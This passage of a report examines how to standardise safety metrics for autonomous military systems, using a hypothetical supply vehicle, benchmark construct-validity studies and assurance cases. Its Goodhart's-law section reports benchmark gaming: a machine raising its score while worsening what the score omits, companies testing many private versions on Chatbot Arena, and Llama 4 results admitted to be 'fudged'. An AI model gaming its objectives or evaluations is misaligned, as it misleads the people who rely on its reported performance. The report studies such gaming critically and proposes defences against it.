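| UL 4600 | Developer chooses most indicators | Process for building the safety case | Developer chooses most | Yes, if the developer includes them |
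| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | No | Testing against metrics set in advance | Provider chooses | Covers risks to health, safety and rights, without a metric |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for specified dangers on motorways |

### Where exactly is the gap?

The lack of thresholds for model metrics is the least troubling gap. No single recall threshold could suit both a mine detector and a camera that detects "No Entry" signs. The metrics are already defined, so a programme that knows its mission can derive the thresholds it needs from a safety target for the whole system.

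Decisions lack these definitions too. Official US defence guidance asks testers to evaluate unintended tasks and suggests counting incorrect decisions, but it doesn't say how to recognise either in a log. It also doesn't say whether to divide the count by runs, hours or the number of times the system faced the choice. For the supply vehicle, different choices on these points alone gave rates of 0, 10 and 40 per cent from the same 100 runs.

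The manual does not require programmes to report harm to people outside the mission. Its examples of safety leave out bystanders. A careful programme can still count harm to villagers, cyclists and the ambulance crew, but leaving them out complies with the manual and does not lower the mission score.

A codified version of one of these measures might count how often the moving vehicle passes within 1.5 metres of a person, per 100 people it passes. It would require measurement by a laser scanner on at least 500 passes, in conditions that match the planned route, and reporting on the same page as the deliveries. Each of these parts already exists in a guidebook, a vehicle regulation or a programme's own test plan. None of the US defence documents combines them, and the UN rule that does covers only motorways.

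## Should the metrics be standardised?

A standard for close passes could specify what counts as one, how testers measure it and how many a vehicle may make. Shared definitions and procedures are easier to defend than a shared limit, because two missions can use the same measurement but require different limits.

### Comparing suppliers

Suppose two suppliers each run their own vehicle on 100 deliveries and count how often it passes within 1.5 metres of a person.

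| | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 5,000 km | 1,000 km |
| People passed | 60 | 20 |
| Close passes | 6 | 3 |
| Close passes per 100 runs | 6 | 3 |
| Close passes per 1,000 km | 1.2 | 3 |
| Close passes per 100 people passed | 10 | 15 |

If the suppliers can choose which rate to report, A will advertise its rate per kilometre and B its rate per run, and each will seem to have the safer vehicle. If a standard required them to report the rate per person passed, A's vehicle would appear safer, although with so few close passes the difference could easily be due to chance.

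Standard metrics also make contracts easier to enforce. A buyer can test a promise of at most 2 close passes per 100 people, but can do little with a promise that the vehicle will "behave safely near people". The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* recommends that the Pentagon test AI models on common benchmarks before it awards a contract. Government staff, not vendors, would lead the tests, and a central repository would hold the metrics and lessons learned. The memo warns that the department otherwise risks buying models that underperform and then paying to revise the contracts. It doesn't estimate how often this happens, so the saving is plausible but its size is unknown.

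Shared metrics would also make better use of scarce expertise. Porter and colleagues expect poor results if each programme invents its own, because few people in the department have the necessary skills. Programmes have little incentive to design metrics that others can reuse, and they are so isolated that one may never learn another has already solved its problem.

### Different missions, different limits

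A 1.5-metre limit makes sense in the village, but it would stop work at the depot, where people load the vehicle as it moves slowly forward, and it might be too small on a fast road. Porter and colleagues think no single set of metrics will suit every system, though they expect metrics for the same type of decision to have much in common. Even the Federation of American Scientists' memo, which argues for a standard framework, recommends benchmarks specific to regions and missions.

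This is a good argument against a universal threshold, but a weaker one against a common way to measure distance. A standard could specify how to measure distance and let each programme set its own threshold before the test.

### Does the metric measure what it claims to?

A metric can be exact and widely used without measuring the quality it is named after. Testers cannot measure safety directly, for example, so they infer it from things they can count. Construct validity is how well a score supports claims about the quality it is meant to represent.

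Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed the construct validity of 445 benchmarks for language models. They began with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, which an AI model screened down to 522. A team of 29 experts then rejected the papers that did not qualify and answered 21 questions about each of the remaining 445.

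| Weakness | Share of benchmarks | A similar mistake with the supply vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of the quality measured | 22% | Reporting "safety" without saying what counts as harm |
| Test items came only from readily available data | 12% | Testing only on the roads nearest the depot |
| No complete real-world tasks | Over 90% | Testing braking and steering but never a whole delivery |
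| No statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 84% | Ranking two vehicles on 6 and 3 close passes |
| No evidence that the benchmark is valid | 47% | Assuming that a wide gap means careful driving |

Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. Almost half of the definitions given were contested, such as that of "harmlessness". Convenient data can also distort scores in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is little evidence of how the model handles large numbers.

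The review has limits. Bean and colleagues had 46 of the papers reviewed twice, and agreement between reviews was moderate, at 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and a benchmark can be valid even if nobody has argued for it. The review also covers language models rather than vehicles. Still, it is strong evidence that a metric can pass peer review without anyone showing that it measures the right thing.

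Standardising a metric too early could spread its faults. About 43 per cent of the benchmarks reused data from earlier ones, so weaknesses in the old data could carry over. Similarly, California's disengagement reports encouraged people to rank driverless car companies by a figure that depended partly on how cautious the safety drivers were.

Standards bodies can reduce this risk by codifying a metric in stages. In the Center for Auto Safety's *AV metrics and safety with Jeff Wishart*, Wishart describes three kinds of document for driving metrics. An information report requires the least consensus, a recommended practice more, and a standard the most. He discusses a recommended practice on what to measure when judging how well an automated vehicle drives.

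Testers can also check a metric's validity before they promote it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two long-established criteria. Measures of the same quality should agree (convergent validity) and be distinguishable from measures of other qualities (discriminant validity).

Suppose testers record the average speed of 30 versions of the supply vehicle's software and score each version on passing distance, how much the vehicle slows near people, and experts' ratings of its care. If all three scores measure care, they should tend to rise and fall together. If passing distance correlates at only 0.1 with the experts' ratings but at −0.9 with average speed, it mostly measures how slowly a version drives. Even if the three scores agreed, they could all still leave out something important, such as whether the vehicle had blocked an ambulance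 station.

### When the score becomes the target

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. The theorem about incomplete objectives describes how a machine can raise its score while worsening whatever the score omits, and companies can do the same.

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings that adjust for each opponent's strength. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions there in one month before it released Llama 4. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they rejected, and nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard was the one available to customers.

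Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

Luck alone can inflate the best score, as with the 20 equally good versions of the supply vehicle's software. If 27 identical models were each rated with a margin of error of ±20 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average.

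How much this raised Chatbot Arena ratings is disputed. *Feedback on Figure 7* objects to a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which testing 20 versions added 100 points. Its own simulation, with 50 identical versions, found an effect about a tenth as large. But the scores of identical versions differ only by luck, while real versions may also differ in ways that please voters, such as tone. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies that large companies got special treatment, on the grounds that any company could submit as many versions as the site could handle. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, which enters its own models.

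Better rules can prevent some of this gaming. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. The site, now called Arena, requires a company that tests a model before release to confirm in writing that it will release the same model (Arena, 2026). If the company releases a different one, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until Arena has retested it. A metric with a fully specified procedure is therefore harder to game than one that leaves the choice of version open.

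Such rules don't stop a company from training a model to suit the test. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Using new questions only partly prevents this. Arena's users write their own prompts, but *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can still overfit to the formats and subjects that are popular on Arena.

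Porter and colleagues suggest several defences against gaming in military tests. Testers should measure each part of a task in more than one way, vary the conditions and locations, and include an expert judgement of the whole mission. Developers should know the mission and what success means, but not the exact formulas testers will use. Testers might also draw a random subset of metrics for each trial. Picking 4 from a pool of 12 would give 495 possible sets, so a supplier would find it hard to prepare only for the set being used.

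Secret formulas conflict with the aim of a testable contract, because a supplier can't agree to meet a limit it has never seen. A public pool of metrics with secret test roads would be a reasonable compromise, although outsiders could not check the secret roads for mistakes. Researchers found the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro by examining its public tasks.

### Four ways to standardise less

Several proposals would give programmes a common structure without prescribing a complete list of metrics. Where a proposal does not specify who would set the thresholds, the table lists the body implied by its procedure.

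| Proposal | Who would set the threshold | What could expose a harm that nobody had listed |
|---|---|---|
| Standardise the process for creating metrics | Each programme | Specialists from several fields, including law and ethics |
| Keep revising the metrics | The programme office, with testers and operators | Operators' experience after each round of tests |
| Certify one task at a time | The authority that grants the certificate | Limited approval, which confines the system to tasks it has been tested on |
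| Require an assurance case | The developer proposes it, and a certifying authority accepts or rejects it | Reviewers who look for reasons the argument could fail |

Porter and colleagues recommend standardising how programmes create or select metrics before standardising the metrics themselves. They want computer scientists, psychologists, statisticians, engineers, operations researchers and military experts to develop the process together, joined by lawyers and philosophers for metrics on matters such as collateral damage. They also propose a central store where programmes could find each other's work. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows what the right process is, and suggest trying many.

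For the supply vehicle, such a process might require a hazard analysis before anyone chose a metric. Specialists who did not know the village could still miss the ambulance station, and a programme could still set an easy threshold.

In *Safe and Effective* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that programme offices keep revising their main metrics with testers and operators, because missions change and technical scores may not match performance in the field. CNAS also wants the offices responsible for AI ethics policy to help turn principles such as "equitable" into quantities that testers can measure, and to share case studies of good practice. It recommends that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to test.

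Revising a metric can make scores hard to compare over time, since a narrower definition can look like an improvement in the vehicle. Testers can avoid this by keeping the measured distances and calculating all results under both the old and new limits. They should also have the power to refuse a change, because a programme office that wants its vehicle to pass has a reason to relax the metric.

**Certification by task.** *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) proposes that a controlling authority should license a system for stated missions, in stated environments and under a stated plan for its use, much as a driving licence permits some vehicles and uses but not others. Its example is a reconnaissance drone that has trouble avoiding obstacles in high winds. The drone's first licence might cover light winds over flat ground.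 Later licences could add either strong winds or obstacles, and only the last would allow both together.

That last step matters because a system can handle two difficulties separately but fail when they occur together. The supply vehicle might likewise need separate approval for villages, for darkness, and for villages in darkness. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomy also recommends certification by task, with standards expected to evolve as systems and test methods improve. It warns that realistic scenarios are expensive to develop and that judging complex decisions can be subjective.

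Limited approval reduces the risk from untested situations, but it does less to prevent harm within an approved task. For example, a vehicle approved for open country could block a farm entrance on every run and keep its approval unless someone measured obstruction.

It is also unclear who should grant the certificate. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* explains that when US naval officials clear an aircraft for flight, they assume a qualified pilot will fly it. A commanding officer separately decides whether to trust the pilot's judgement in abnormal conditions. An aircraft that makes its own decisions needs both kinds of approval. The Institute for Defense Analyses has described military safety bodies that already act much like certifiers but whose work was poorly integrated with development and other testing.

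Assurance cases include the safety cases in UL 4600, but can also cover qualities such as security and reliability. As *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019) puts it, "A pile of evidence is not an argument", so each case needs an argument that connects the evidence to the claim.

The main claim for the supply vehicle might be that it will not injure anyone in the village. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the vehicle detects people, predicts where they will go, leaves them enough room and stops when its confidence is low. Recall on test images would support the claim about detection, and measured passing distances would support the claim about room. The developer could then drop any metric that supports none of the claims and see which claims still lack a metric or other evidence.

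Reviewers then look for "defeaters", the Department of Defense guidebook's term for reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence. The claim about detection would have a defeater if none of the test images showed a person in a wheelchair. The developer would then have to test the system on such images, restrict the claim or explain why the omission doesn't matter.

Assurance cases also require developers to consider why a system behaves well. Tate describes an analysis of PilotNet, a self-steering system from NVIDIA. It showed that the system largely ignored the road surface and relied on features that indicated where the road was not. A record of good steering would therefore be weak evidence that the system would notice a hole in the road.

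The approach works well for harm outside the objective because it gives limits on behaviour the same standing as abilities. Tate observes that testers have usually concentrated on what a system can do, while safety-critical systems also need evidence of what they won't do. Tate and colleagues cite a computer science result that any claim about dependability can be divided into claims about what must eventually happen and what must never happen. The pallets must eventually be delivered and a cyclist must never be injured, so a case that contained only mission results would be visibly incomplete.

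Assurance cases are laborious, and it is hard to say how much confidence a finished one deserves. If the main claim depends on four smaller claims all being true, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the main claim has about an 81 per cent chance. In practice the smaller claims are rarely independent, and the 95 per cent may itself be a guess. Thresholds for the individual metrics also remain a matter of judgement, and the developer has an interest in making them lenient.

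A narrow main claim can leave out a harm, just as a narrow mission score can. If the developer claims only that the vehicle will not hit anyone, a blocked ambulance station exit is irrelevant to the argument. If the certifying authority requires the claim that the vehicle will not endanger anyone along the route, the blocked exit becomes a defeater. A villager could have pointed it out before the first delivery if the authority had shown the case to people outside the programme.
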